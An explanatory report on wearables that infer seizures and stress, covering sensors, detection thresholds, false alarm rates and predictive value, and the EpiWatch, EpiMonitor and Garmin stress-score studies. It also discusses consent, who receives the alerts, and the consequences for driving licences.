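# Consent and error in wearables that infer emotional and neurological states

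## What wearables measure and how their errors are counted

A wearable is a small electronic device that is worn for hours or days at a time and records data about the body. Watches are the most common form, but there are also rings, armbands, headbands and earbuds. Most people know wearables as step counters and pulse meters, but some now come with software that uses the sensor readings to draw conclusions, called inferences, about the wearer's state. It might infer that an epileptic seizure is under way, that stress is high or that a depression may be coming on. A person can check a watch's pulse reading by counting beats at the neck, but there is no comparable way to check an inference of stress.

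Some of these products are medical devices, such as Embrace, a seizure-detecting wristband from Empatica that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in January 2018. Others are consumer electronics, such as Fitbit's Sense 2 smartwatch, which introduced an algorithm that flags bodily signs of stress. People wear these products all day, and most of the time they are not having a seizure or feeling particularly stressed. This affects the products' error rates more than the quality of the sensors does.

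### The sensors

*Stress in action wearables database* (Schoenmakers, Saygin and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of devices for stress researchers, distinguishes signals from parameters. A signal is a sensor's continuous recording, such as the trace from an optical pulse sensor. A parameter, such as heart rate, is a number that software calculates from a signal over a period of time. An inference about someone's emotional or neurological state is further removed from the sensor's recording than a parameter is.

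The accelerometer measures acceleration, usually along three axes. It easily detects the rhythmic jerking of the limbs in a tonic-clonic seizure, which convulses the whole body. It is of little use for a focal seizure, which starts in one part of the brain and often involves hardly any movement.

The optical pulse sensor (photoplethysmography, or PPG) shines green, red or infrared light into the skin and measures how much the tissue absorbs or reflects. That amount changes as blood volume rises and falls with each heartbeat, so software can derive heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity directly, through electrodes on the skin. *Artificial intelligence in wearable seizure detection devices* (Ho, Ostrem and Hillis, 2026) lists a comparison on 11 patients in which a classifier detected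 70% of seizures from a wearable ECG and 32% from a wrist PPG, with roughly two false alarms an hour with each sensor.

Two electrodes measure skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, which is how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweat raises conductance, and the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls the sweat glands. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, describe a slowly changing baseline, typically 2 to 20 microsiemens, and quicker responses that rise in one to three seconds and take two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. Heat, exertion and fear all cause sweating.

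Surface electromyography records the electrical activity of a muscle, often through an adhesive patch over the biceps. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain. Hospitals place electrodes across the whole scalp, while headbands and earbuds use only a few, many of them dry electrodes that need no conductive gel. Electrodes in or behind the ear mostly pick up activity in the temporal lobes, as Ho and colleagues note, so they can miss a seizure elsewhere in the brain. EEG is the only sensor covered here that records the brain itself. With the others, software has to infer what the brain is doing from its effects on the muscles, heart and sweat glands.

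### From signal to alert

Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021) tested and described the Empatica algorithm in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*. The wristband samples acceleration 32 times a second and skin conductance four times a second. Software divides both signals into ten-second windows, with a new window starting every 2.5 seconds. From each window it computes 40 features, which are numbers that summarise the frequency and shape of the signals. The developers started with 160 features and kept the 40 that gave the best performance for the computing power available on a wristband.

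A classifier then turns the features into a probability that the window contains a seizure. Empatica trained its classifier on hospital recordings of seizures and on everyday activities that resemble them, such as brushing teeth, clapping and driving on rough roads. In the simplest decision rule, the device raises an alert when the probability exceeds a threshold. Designers often add safeguards against a single odd window. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* (Torad, Thabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype armband that raises an alarm only when the probability passes 0.85 and consecutive windows agree, then stays silent for 60 seconds. Waiting for agreement delays the alarm. The armband's median delay was 61.5 seconds, against an average of 37 for the Empatica wristband, though the two also differ in sensors and patients.

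Before any of this, stress detection needs an extra step to handle artefacts, which are signal disturbances from ordinary life that are unrelated to stress. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Fitbit algorithm does this. Hand washing wets the electrodes and looks like a surge of sweat, so a filter drops minutes in which conductance rises while the watch's pressure sensor fluctuates. A loose strap breaks contact and produces false drops and spikes, so the software discards any minute in which contact is lost for at least half the time, plus the five minutes after. Another filter removes heart rate readings during probable exercise. The windows are 31 minutes long, far longer than for seizures, and move forward one minute at a time.

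Small choices in processing and modelling the data change the result a lot. Liu and Ning point to two studies that tested stress detection on the same public dataset, using people whose data the model had not been trained on. One reported 97% accuracy and the other 85%. The studies used different features, classifiers, window lengths, step sizes and normalisation, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

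The threshold is the choice whose effect is easiest to see. Onorati and colleagues ran the same algorithm at two settings on the same recordings, 429 days of wear by 152 patients in hospital epilepsy units. At the sensitive setting, the wristband caught 65 of 66 tonic-clonic seizures and raised 357 false alarms. At the stricter setting, it caught 63 and raised 113. Statistics cannot settle whether avoiding 244 false alarms is worth missing two more seizures. A parent whose child sleeps alone may well want the sensitive setting at night, especially as the study recorded no false alarms during rest, but may want the stricter one at school.

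For a fair test, researchers have to fix the threshold beforehand. Otherwise, they could choose whichever setting looks best on the test data. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (2025) lists a fixed threshold among the requirements for a "phase 3" validation of a seizure device, along with at least 20 patients with seizures, at least 30 seizures, more than one hospital and real-time detection.

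### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the device detects. Specificity is the share of event-free periods, or people, that it correctly leaves unflagged. Neither means much alone. In one of Liu and Ning's experiments a stress model had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 3.4%: it called nearly everything stress. (They add that it ranked the samples reasonably well, so a different threshold might have corrected much of the error.)

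Specificity is hard to compute for a device that runs all day, because nobody can count the occasions when a seizure did not happen. Onorati and colleagues handled this by dividing the seizure-free time into segments as long as an average seizure. This gave a specificity close to 0.99, even though only about one alert in seven was real. The false alarm rate, which is the number of alerts without a real event per 24 hours of wear, is more useful. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio, 2026), a pooled analysis of 31 studies, found that wearables caught 89.9% of tonic-clonic seizures with 1.43 false alarms per 24 hours.

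What the person receiving an alert wants to know is the chance that this one is real. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among the people monitored:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical wristband flags people who are becoming depressed, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 office workers, 20 of whom are becoming depressed (a base rate of 2%), it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 98, a tenth of the other 980. Since 18 of its 116 flags are correct, its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 16%. At a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are becoming depressed, the same wristband correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 80, so its PPV is about 69%.

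For alarms over time the same reasoning gives a simpler form, with events per day in place of the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × events per day) / (sensitivity × events per day + false alarm rate)

At the sensitive setting, Onorati and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.98 and 0.83 false alarms per 24 hours. Their patients had about 0.15 seizures a day, so the formula gives a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are real) of 15%, which matches the value they reported. If the false alarm rate held steady, 54% of alerts would be real for a wearer with one seizure a day, but only about 4% for a wearer with one a month. The fewer seizures a patient has, the less likely an alert is to be real. Onorati and colleagues suggest that this variation may be why the FDA judged the device on sensitivity and false alarm rate, not PPV.

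Average false alarm rates also hide differences between patients. Nearly half the patients in that study had no false alarms, and 15% had more than two a day. Researchers calculate these averages in different ways. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing EEG seizure detectors, adds up the counts from all patients before dividing, and warns that its figures are not directly comparable with those of a public competition that averages patient by patient.

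### Errors against what?

All these measures compare the device's output with the truth, and how well anyone can establish the truth depends on the target. The target may be an event that an outside reference can confirm, a condition of the body, or a feeling that only the wearer can report.

Seizures have a good reference, video-EEG, which combines a hospital recording of brain activity with video. In the Empatica study, three neurologists read these recordings without seeing the wristband data, and a seizure counted if two of them agreed. An error is therefore a factual mistake, but how errors are counted still depends partly on convention. *SzCORE* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating EEG detectors, points out that scoring second by second and scoring seizure by seizure can give very different results. Only the seizure-by-seizure count shows how many seizures a patient had and how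 many the device missed. *RobustSeiz* accepts an alarm from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it, whereas Onorati and colleagues required one during the seizure. The bigger problem is that video-EEG is done in the hospital. At home the reference is usually a diary, and Mohamed and colleagues cite a study in which patients failed to report 55.5% of their recorded seizures, and 85.8% of those during sleep, so some "false" alarms at home could be seizures that nobody noticed.

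A wearable can measure arousal, the activation of the sympathetic nervous system, correctly and still display the wrong label, because arousal has many causes. For example, a watch could measure a cyclist's heart rate correctly and mistake exertion for stress. In *Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets*, Chen, Tang and Zhou (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people played either a calm exploration game or a stressful survival game while cycling at different speeds. Heart rate was 9.14 beats a minute higher when people cycled at 24 km/h than when they sat still. It was 1.69 beats a minute higher in the stressful game than in the calm one, a difference small enough to be chance.

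The reference labels are also less reliable here. Google's team put 45 people through a standard stress test, a mock job interview followed by surprise arithmetic. When the team labelled the test phases as stress and the rest periods as calm, the model scored higher, but it had learned slow shifts in baseline instead of the onset of arousal. So they went through the signals by hand and marked the minutes that looked like arousal. That choice is defensible, but it means the labels came partly from the same signals the algorithm was learning to read.

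Stress has no universally accepted quantitative definition, according to *A quantitative, multimodal wearable bioelectronic device for comprehensive stress assessment and sub-classification* (2026). Researchers instead rely on self-report, the task they set, or biological markers such as the hormone cortisol, and these may disagree. The same rise in heart rate can go with different levels of stress in different people. To measure stress in daily life, Google's team asked 87 volunteers several times a day how stressed they felt, from 1 to 5, and counted 3 and above as stress. A cutoff of 4 would have changed the watch's error rate with no change in the watch or in anyone's feelings. Error here means disagreement between a score and a person's own account. People do misremember and misreport, but no third instrument can show whether the score or the account is wrong. Someone disputing a stress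 score therefore has only their own account, whereas someone disputing a seizure alert can ask for a hospital recording.

### Consent, and who receives the inference

Valid consent has four elements. It is informed when the person knows what the device records, what the software infers from it, how often the inference is wrong and who will see it. It is specific, so consent to heart rate tracking does not cover a depression forecast that the maker later builds on the same data. It is freely given, which means that no penalty for refusing is severe enough to remove real choice. It is also revocable, so withdrawing should stop collection and, ideally, delete past inferences. Real cases rarely fit these conditions neatly. Google recruited its volunteers from its own employees, with informed consent, an ethics board's approval and $50 in store credit. Nothing suggests that anyone felt pressured,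 but the company was both employer and manufacturer. For children, a parent consents, and the parent is often also the carer who gets the alerts.

The wearer is seldom the only person who receives a wearable's data. According to the FDA's (2025) summary of EpiMonitor, Empatica's current seizure-alert system, the wristband messages the wearer's phone when it detects a likely seizure. The phone then contacts Empatica's servers, which call and text a carer chosen by the wearer. The phone also sends raw sensor data continuously, and clinicians can view it through an online portal. With other products, the recipient may be an employer who hands out the devices, an insurer who rewards people for wearing them, or the state, through its courts and police. A carer who gets a false alarm can call the wearer and find out within a minute, but an employer or insurer has no such quick way to check a stress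 score.

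## Seizure-detecting watches: EpiWatch and EpiMonitor

Seizure detection has the clearest purpose and the strongest evidence of any inference that wearables make about the nervous system. A person having a tonic-clonic seizure is unconscious and cannot call for help, so the watch has to alert someone else.

### Why people want an alarm

The most serious danger is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), in which someone with epilepsy dies and doctors can find no other cause. *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors* (Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues, 2024) cites yearly SUDEP rates of about 1.2 per 1,000 people with epilepsy, 6.1 per 1,000 among those who had one or two tonic-clonic seizures in the past year, and 18 per 1,000 among those who had three or more. *Wearable and bed-based technologies to detect tonic-clonic seizures in people with epilepsy* (Health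 Technology Wales, 2026), an appraisal for the Welsh health service, cites an estimate that a quarter of people with tonic-clonic seizures are seriously injured by one every year.

In theory an alarm helps because a carer can give simple first aid by turning the person over, keeping the airway open and moving hard objects out of reach. But the carer has to arrive quickly. An international clinical guideline from 2021 only weakly recommends seizure wearables, mainly for people who do not share a bedroom and whose carers can reach them within five minutes. Someone whose nearest relative lives an hour away would not meet that condition, however good the watch.

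The alarms also provide a count of seizures. Doctors adjust epilepsy drugs, and researchers judge new ones, largely by the seizures that patients record in diaries, which are unreliable. In a study that Mohamed and colleagues cite, patients left out 73.2% of focal seizures that impair awareness. People cannot record seizures that they slept through or do not remember. A device that makes many mistakes could still keep a better record than a diary.

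### EpiWatch in hospital

EpiWatch is an app for an ordinary Apple Watch that detects tonic-clonic seizures and alerts carers. Its developer, EpiWatch Inc., paid for its phase III trial. Krauss, Shah and colleagues presented the results at a conference in *High Accuracy for Detecting Tonic Clonic Seizures (TCSs) Using an Apple Watch* (2024), and the full paper followed in May 2026.

The researchers enrolled 242 children and adults, aged five and over, in six hospital epilepsy units. Participants wore the watch for about two and a half days on average during video-EEG monitoring, and a panel of specialists who could not see the app's output decided which events were tonic-clonic seizures. Only 37 participants had one. They had 47 in total, and the app detected 46. It missed one while a carer was holding down the arm with the watch on it. Holding someone still is a natural but wrong reaction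 to a convulsion. The app's sensitivity was 98%, but with only 47 seizures, this result is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%, even if each seizure counts as independent of the others.

In 16,189 hours of monitoring, the app also raised 56 false alarms, or one for every 12 days of wear. The American Academy of Neurology (2026) reported in *Study: Smartwatch app detects seizures with low rate of false alarms* that 87% of participants had none. That figure largely reflects how short the stays were, since about four in five wearers would have had no false alarm even if all of them had exactly the average rate.

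The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as false. Of the 56 alarms, 20 were for other kinds of seizure with visible movement, which most parents would want to know about. The academy linked 35 to video games and other repetitive movements. If only alerts without any seizure count as false, the rate drops from 0.083 to about 0.053 per 24 hours.

According to the academy's announcement, EpiWatch's false alarm rate is 90% below that of other devices, which it lists as 0.67 to 2.52 a day. The gap would be smaller with different comparison devices. The 31 studies that Mohamed and colleagues pooled include wrist-worn devices with 0.11, 0.13 and 0.19 false alarms a day, and a muscle patch with 0.02. In a Canadian hospital study of 72 adults, led by Amirhossein Jahani of the Université de Montréal and published in January 2026, Empatica's Embrace2 wristband had 0.08 a day, the same rate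 as EpiWatch.

The pooled average of 89.9% sensitivity and 1.43 false alarms per 24 hours is also a poor benchmark, because individual studies ranged from 0.02 to 53.2 false alarms a day. I², the share of variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 99.6%. The studies differed in sensors, seizure types and patients. Some excluded sleep or periods of bad signal, and some tested an algorithm partly on its own training data. Mohamed and colleagues therefore advise caution about the pooled rate. Their search also ended in July 2025, before the EpiWatch paper. Recent devices do seem to be better, since seven of the eight newest studies had fewer than one false alarm a day.

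Nearly all of these results come from hospitals, where patients do not do everyday activities such as cooking, cycling or playing with a dog. *Movement Disorders and Smart Wrist Devices*, a review, lists a 206-day test in which an Apple Watch seizure app had 0.05 false alarms a day among hospital patients and 0.1 among outpatients. If EpiWatch's false alarm rate also doubled outside the hospital, its wearers would get one every six days.

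### EpiMonitor at home

EpiMonitor combines the algorithm from Empatica's earlier wristbands with a newer sensor band, and Empatica has tested it in daily life. *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector* (Chen, Bistoni and colleagues, 2025), written by four Empatica employees, covers 2,491 days of wear by 35 people aged 9 to 78, an average of about ten weeks each. The wristband detected 103 of their 107 tonic-clonic seizures and raised 0.24 false alarms a day, about three times EpiWatch's hospital rate.

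Participants wore no scalp electrodes, so the researchers relied on carers' reports and raters' reviews to identify seizures. Carers could confirm a wristband alert or mark it as false, and could log seizures that had set off no alert. Two blinded raters then independently reviewed the wristband's signals for each event.

The procedure is sensible, but it has a large gap because it doesn't count seizures that set off no alert and that nobody saw. People at home sleep through many of their seizures, so the raw 96% (94% after a correction for patients with several seizures) is probably somewhat too high. Eight more missed seizures at night would lower the raw figure to 90%. The raters also worked from the signals that had triggered the alert, so a movement that the algorithm classified as a seizure may have looked like one to them too.

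All 35 people had at least one seizure during the study, and on average they had one every 23 days. The results therefore leave out people whose drugs control their seizures, about two-thirds of those with epilepsy.

A minority of wearers had many false alarms, which pulled up the average. Four wearers had none, and 24 of the 35 had at most one every five days. Only 8.3% of false alarms came at night, or roughly one every 50 nights. The risk of SUDEP is greatest among people alone at night, so someone who wears the device only in bed gets much of the possible benefit with few false alarms.

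### How many alerts are real

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, falls steeply as seizures become rarer. At the rates from its trial, EpiWatch would catch about 35 of the 36 seizures a year in someone who has three tonic-clonic seizures a month. It would also raise about 30 false alarms, so about 54% of its alerts would be real. For someone with one seizure a year, it would produce one real alert and the same 30 false ones, so about 3% would be real.

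In the home data, EpiMonitor gave 0.24 false alarms a day over 2,491 days, or about 600 in total. It detected 103 seizures, so roughly 15% of its alerts were real. The wearers in this group had frequent seizures. The table below extends the calculation to other wearers.

| Tonic-clonic seizures | EpiWatch, hospital rates | EpiMonitor, home rates | Average of 31 pooled studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a month | 54% | 28% | 6% |
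| One a month | 28% | 12% | 2% |
| One a year | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in a year | 30 | 88 | 522 |

The columns can't be used to rank the products, because EpiWatch's figures come from hospital and its rate at home is unknown. Health Technology Wales reports positive predictive values of 14% to 54% for wristbands that combine movement and skin conductance. It concludes that around half of the alarms from these wristbands and similar armbands are true seizures, but for the wristbands, half is near the top of the reported range.

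An alarm with a low predictive value can still be worth buying. A person who sleeps alone may accept 30 false alarms a year for one real one, because each false alarm leads only to a phone call and the real one could save a life. This works only if someone keeps answering the calls.

### Focal seizures

Many people with epilepsy have focal seizures, either alone or alongside tonic-clonic ones, and these are hard to detect from the wrist. In Jahani's Canadian study, Embrace2 detected all 16 tonic-clonic seizures and none of the 510 focal ones, according to *Mixed Results for Wearable Device's Seizure Detection*, a news summary of the study. The wristband performed as designed, since Empatica's *Indications For Use and Safety Information* limits it to detecting patterns that may accompany generalised tonic-clonic seizures, as an addition to other monitoring and during periods of rest. Even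 so, a doctor who relied only on its log would have missed 510 of the patients' 526 seizures.

Researchers mostly try to detect focal seizures from the heart, which often speeds up during one. Across nine studies, seven of them using heart rate and its variability, Mohamed and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 73.5% and 2.85 false alarms a day. The three studies that tested only focal seizures had 13.4, 30 and 50.6 false alarms a day. Results tend to be better in patients whose hearts race during seizures, and a new patient may not be one of them.

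The Danish trial in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* shows how much this selection matters. The researchers fixed an ECG patch to each patient's chest, and software on a connected phone looked for a pattern in the intervals between heartbeats that is typical of seizures. It set each patient's alarm threshold 5% above the highest value from that patient's first 24 hours. Of 101 patients, 36 had seizures, and the main analysis covered only the 17 whose heart rate rose by more than 50 beats a minute in their first recorded seizure. In these 17, the system detected all 19 tonic-clonic seizures and 19 of 23 focal ones (82.6%), with an average of 2.5 false alarms a day.

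In the other 19 patients, the system detected only 12 of 73 seizures, all of them focal. Across both groups, it detected 31 of 96 focal seizures, about a third. An ordinary smartwatch can measure the rise in heart rate, so a patient can find out which group they belong to, but only after somebody has recorded a seizure.

In the same trial, the phone checked for false alarms during the day by giving the patient a simple sum and a memory task after each alarm and asking whether the alarm was right. Patients or carers used this check for 62 of the 73 alarms. They cancelled all 47 false alarms and confirmed all 15 seizures, and the test identified every seizure in which consciousness was impaired. This works very well for counting seizures, but when the alarms are used for safety, it doesn't reduce the number of interruptions, which stays at two or three a day.

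Wearables that record the brain directly, with EEG, can still produce many false detections. In *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device*, Swinnen, Bhagubai and colleagues (2026) tested EEG electrodes behind the ear together with a chest ECG in 192 adults, who had 616 focal seizures in hospital. An algorithm later analyzed the recordings and flagged 447 of the seizures (73%), but its precision (positive predictive value) was 0.004, meaning that about one flag in 250 was a seizure. The average patient had more than six false flags an hour.

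A human expert then reviewed the flagged segments, which took about eight minutes for each day of recording. Precision rose to 0.83, but the expert accepted only 193 seizures, rejecting more than half of the real ones the algorithm had found, and sensitivity fell to 31%. The expert recognised 82% of the focal seizures that spread into convulsions, 37% of those with impaired awareness and 14% of those in which the patient stayed aware. The expert recognised only 6% of seizures from the frontal lobe, which is far from the electrodes.

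Swinnen and colleagues note that a diary has similarly poor sensitivity and lower precision (0.60). They also found a sensitivity of 74% for seizures with both a clear EEG pattern and a racing heart, but they calculated this after the fact and have not yet tested it on new patients. For focal seizures not selected by type, the Danish patch and the behind-the-ear electrodes each caught about one in three, which is too few for a family to rely on either as an alarm.

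### What false alarms do to the people who get them

Hadady, Klivényi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 242 users of seizure-detecting wearables in late 2021 for *Real-world user experience with seizure detection wearable devices in the home environment*. After a median of 14 months, 84% were still using the device, and 30% said that alarms had reduced seizure-related injuries. Among those who had stopped because of the device, 18 blamed false alarms and 10 blamed missed seizures. Only two stopped because of how it looked, although earlier surveys of people who had never owned one had suggested that appearance would matter a lot.

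The researchers reached many of these users through customer lists from Empatica and NightWatch, which makes a nighttime armband. People who had stopped using their device were less likely to reply, so the true drop-out rate is probably higher. The typical user reported few false alarms, between 0 and 0.43 a day, so the survey is weak evidence of how people cope with frequent ones.

Carers get modest relief. Health Technology Wales describes a trial in which parents used the NightWatch armband for two months. Their average score on a 13-point scale of carer strain fell from 8.0 to 7.1, which is still above the high-strain threshold of seven. Their sleep did not measurably improve. The appraisal found no evidence on whether the device affects deaths.

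Goldenholz and colleagues used simulation to estimate how accurate a seizure detector needs to be. They generated realistic seizure histories for thousands of imaginary patients, gave them detectors of varying quality, and looked at five uses: drug trials, adjusting medication in clinic, preventing injury, preventing SUDEP, and treating clusters of seizures. For the last three, sensitivity was almost all that mattered. A detector that caught 90% of seizures prevented about 90% of the simulated deaths, however many false alarms it raised.

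That result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model assumes that every detected seizure brings a carer in time and that the carer always succeeds. It leaves out carers who turn off their phones at night after repeated false alarms from activities such as toothbrushing. The researchers acknowledge that users' patience would limit the number of false alarms in practice. Nobody has measured that limit, which is probably the most useful figure still missing.

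In the clinic simulation, a simulated doctor compared the latest seizure count with the previous one every three months, and often raised the dose if the count had not at least halved. Decisions based on wearable data led to more medication than decisions based on diaries. Patients also had fewer seizures, provided that the device raised no more than one false alarm a day. As false alarms increased, so did both medication and seizures.

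The simulated doctors reduced the effect of false alarms by subtracting the expected number from each count. Real doctors would find that harder, because false alarm rates vary so much between wearers. At EpiMonitor's average rate, a doctor would subtract about 22 alarms from a three-month count. That would remove up to 22 real seizures from the count of a wearer who had no false alarms, and leave 28 false alarms in the count of a wearer who had 50. A carer's verdict on each alert, which EpiMonitor already collects, is a much better correction than an average.

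In the American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (June 2026), the society and two epilepsy charities support validated devices as part of epilepsy care and ask insurers to pay for them. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because too many alerts are false, and find insufficient evidence that the devices prevent sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Companies should not imply that they do. A month earlier, in the American Academy of Neurology's announcement of the EpiWatch results, the study author James Wheless spoke of reliable alerts helping to reduce sudden unexpected deaths. That hope is reasonable, since carers cannot help with a seizure they do not know about, but the trial measured only detection.

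### Who agrees, and who gets the alert

Most wearers will readily agree that a carer should get the alerts, since that is the purpose of the product. But EpiMonitor's alerts can also include the wearer's location, a feature that Health Technology Wales found in only two of the eight devices with UK approval. At the average rate of false alarms in home use, a 20-year-old whose mother is the emergency contact could send her their location 88 times a year for no medical reason. Many families would not mind this, but some would, so the wearer should be told the number before choosing.

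Good consent would reflect the wearer's own seizure type and frequency. "98% sensitive, with a false alarm every 12 days" is a fair summary of a trial, but someone with one convulsion a year should be told that about 30 of every 31 alerts will be false, and someone with focal seizures should be told that the watch will probably not detect them. Some patients have no reliable figures. The American Epilepsy Society notes that researchers have not adequately studied these devices in people of colour. It also advises doctors and families to agree in advance who will receive alerts and how they will respond, and to review the arrangement after a trial period, when the wearer knows their own false alarm rate.

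Experts told Health Technology Wales that people in social care in Wales already use such devices, and that these may allow someone to live independently instead of in residential care or with a live-in carer. That is a large benefit, but it also means that a person who refuses the watch might lose their home, which makes their consent less free, even if they sign a form. Offering another form of support alongside the device would help more than improving the consent form.

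The Danish trial, which took patients from the age of four, asked for the child's agreement (assent) as well as the parents' consent. Outside research, no ethics committee requires a company to do this when a family signs up. A six-year-old who starts wearing a wristband for good reasons may still be wearing it at 16, with the same parent getting the same alerts. By then the decision should be largely the wearer's, but nothing in the technology prompts the family to discuss it.

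Adults with severe intellectual disabilities may never be able to consent, and they are a large group among people with epilepsy because intellectual disability is the most common condition accompanying childhood epilepsy. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for such a person to act in their best interests and to consider less restrictive options. A wristband can easily meet these requirements, because the alternative is often a camera or a member of staff in the bedroom.

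Carers still have to watch for refusal. The American Epilepsy Society lists as a technical limitation of the devices that children and people with developmental delay may find them bothersome and take them off. For some wearers, taking the device off may be the only way to refuse it. It may also mean that the band hurts. In a residential-care study described by Health Technology Wales, researchers cured three cases of skin irritation by loosening the armband and removing paint from the sensor. Carers should find out why the wearer removed the band before putting it back on.

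These wearers also have the least say over individual errors. The Danish phone test let patients cancel false alarms, but the phone stayed silent for children under ten and people with intellectual disabilities. The evidence that users like their devices also comes mostly from other people, and patients filled in only 28% of the questionnaires in the survey by Hadady and colleagues.

### Seizure records and driving

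The record of a false alarm may last for years, long after a carer has forgotten it. For most adults with epilepsy, the first thing such a record could put at risk is their driving licence.

Driving licence rules depend on how long a person has gone without a seizure. In Britain, people usually need 12 months without one to hold a car licence, with exceptions for some, such as those who have only ever had seizures in their sleep. Drivers must report seizures to the licensing agency themselves. American states set their own periods, often between three months and a year, and a few require doctors to report patients.

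An alert log fits these rules badly. For a person nearing the end of a seizure-free year, almost every alert is false. Someone who had no seizures and got false alarms at EpiWatch's hospital rate would have about 30 alerts in the log over the year, all of them false. Treating an unconfirmed alert as a seizure would take licences from safe drivers. Missed seizures are more dangerous to other road users. A wrist-worn detector can miss every focal seizure, including those that impair awareness, so a log with no alerts doesn't prove that somebody is fit to drive.

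True alerts that surprise the wearer raise a harder problem. Someone who believes they are seizure-free may learn from a watch that they convulse in their sleep. This is medically valuable because it means their treatment is failing and their risk of SUDEP is higher than anyone thought. It may also oblige them to report the seizure and stop driving, at least temporarily. With only a seizure diary, they would have kept driving in good faith. Some people will foresee this and leave the watch off, and those who most need to drive to work have the strongest reason to do so. Doctors who prescribe a seizure watch should explain this at the start, and a licensing authority that wants honest reporting should ask for clinical confirmation (a witness or an EEG) before acting on an alert.

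Other institutions could make the same mistakes with the same data. The American Epilepsy Society calls ownership of the data "legally ambiguous" once they leave direct care, and lists insurers, employers and disability adjudicators as possible unintended users. If a wristband missed a patient's daily focal seizures, an adjudicator could see a year's log with no events and conclude that the claimant was well.

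## Stress scores: the Garmin study and tests of stress-detection models

No hospital recording can confirm a stress score, so the best available test is to ask wearers repeatedly how stressed they feel and check whether the score rises when they report more stress. Researchers in the Netherlands and Germany did this with hundreds of students and found that the score barely changed with the stress they reported.

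### The Garmin study

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, compared Garmin watch recordings with wearers' answers to ecological momentary assessments, which are short surveys that people complete during daily life, usually on a phone. The data came from WARN-D, a project that aims to build an early warning system for depression in students. The researchers set aside some participants' data for testing prediction models later, which left 1,193 students at Dutch institutions. About 81% were women, and the average age was 22.5.

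Each student was asked to wear a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), along with a similar statement about tiredness. Each morning they also rated how well they slept.

The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. Garmin calls scores up to 25 a resting state, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium and 76 to 100 high. The researchers compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery", another score out of 100, which is meant to show how much energy the wearer has left. For sleep, they used the number of hours the watch recorded.

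Theory gave them little guidance on which watch readings counted as "right now", so they tried several time windows. They averaged the scores over 15, 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes before, around or after each survey, which made 15 versions of the data. The main analysis used the half-hour around each survey and excluded students with less than a quarter of the possible data, leaving 730 students for stress, 709 for sleep and 781 for tiredness.

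A simple correlation across all the answers would mix up two questions. One is whether stressed people have higher scores than calm people. The other is whether one person's score goes up when that person feels more stressed than usual, which is what somebody looking at their wrist wants to know. Siepe and colleagues separated the two with a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

watch score = person's baseline + b × (current answer − person's usual answer) + effect of the person's usual answer + effect of the time of day + error

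The model gives each student their own baseline and their own b, and assumes that each of these follows a bell curve across students. The average b for stress was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.63. For a student with the average b, the predicted score is therefore about 3 points out of 100 higher when they feel extremely stressed (7) than when they feel no stress at all (1). The model's predictions were typically off by about 22 points.

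The table below gives the results for all three comparisons. The standardised association is the number of standard deviations the watch reading changes when the survey answer changes by one standard deviation. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they rose and fell together exactly.

| Survey answer | Watch reading | Change per survey point | Standardised association | Typical error |
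|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 21.7 points |
| Tiredness | Body battery | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 20.5 points |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | +0.33 hours | 0.26 | 1.3 hours |

The association for sleep is ten times as strong as the one for stress, even though sleep quality and sleep duration are different things. The association for tiredness is negative, as expected, because a tired person should have a lower Body Battery score.

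Time of day affected the stress score much more than felt stress did. Scores were about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning, and about 23 points higher in the evening. The evening difference is more than seven times the gap in score between a student's calmest and most stressed answers. Once the researchers took time of day out of the model, felt stress accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. For an average student at midday, the model predicts a score of about 46 if they feel no stress and about 49 if they feel as stressed as the scale allows, both of which Garmin classes as "low stress".

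Averages can hide people for whom the score works well, and the students did differ. If their slopes follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about 35% of them had scores that tended to fall when they felt more stressed. The 2.5% of students with the steepest slopes would see their scores rise by 18 points or more between the lowest and highest answers, but for most of them that rise is still smaller than the typical error. Students who were more stressed than others over the whole study also had slightly higher scores, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

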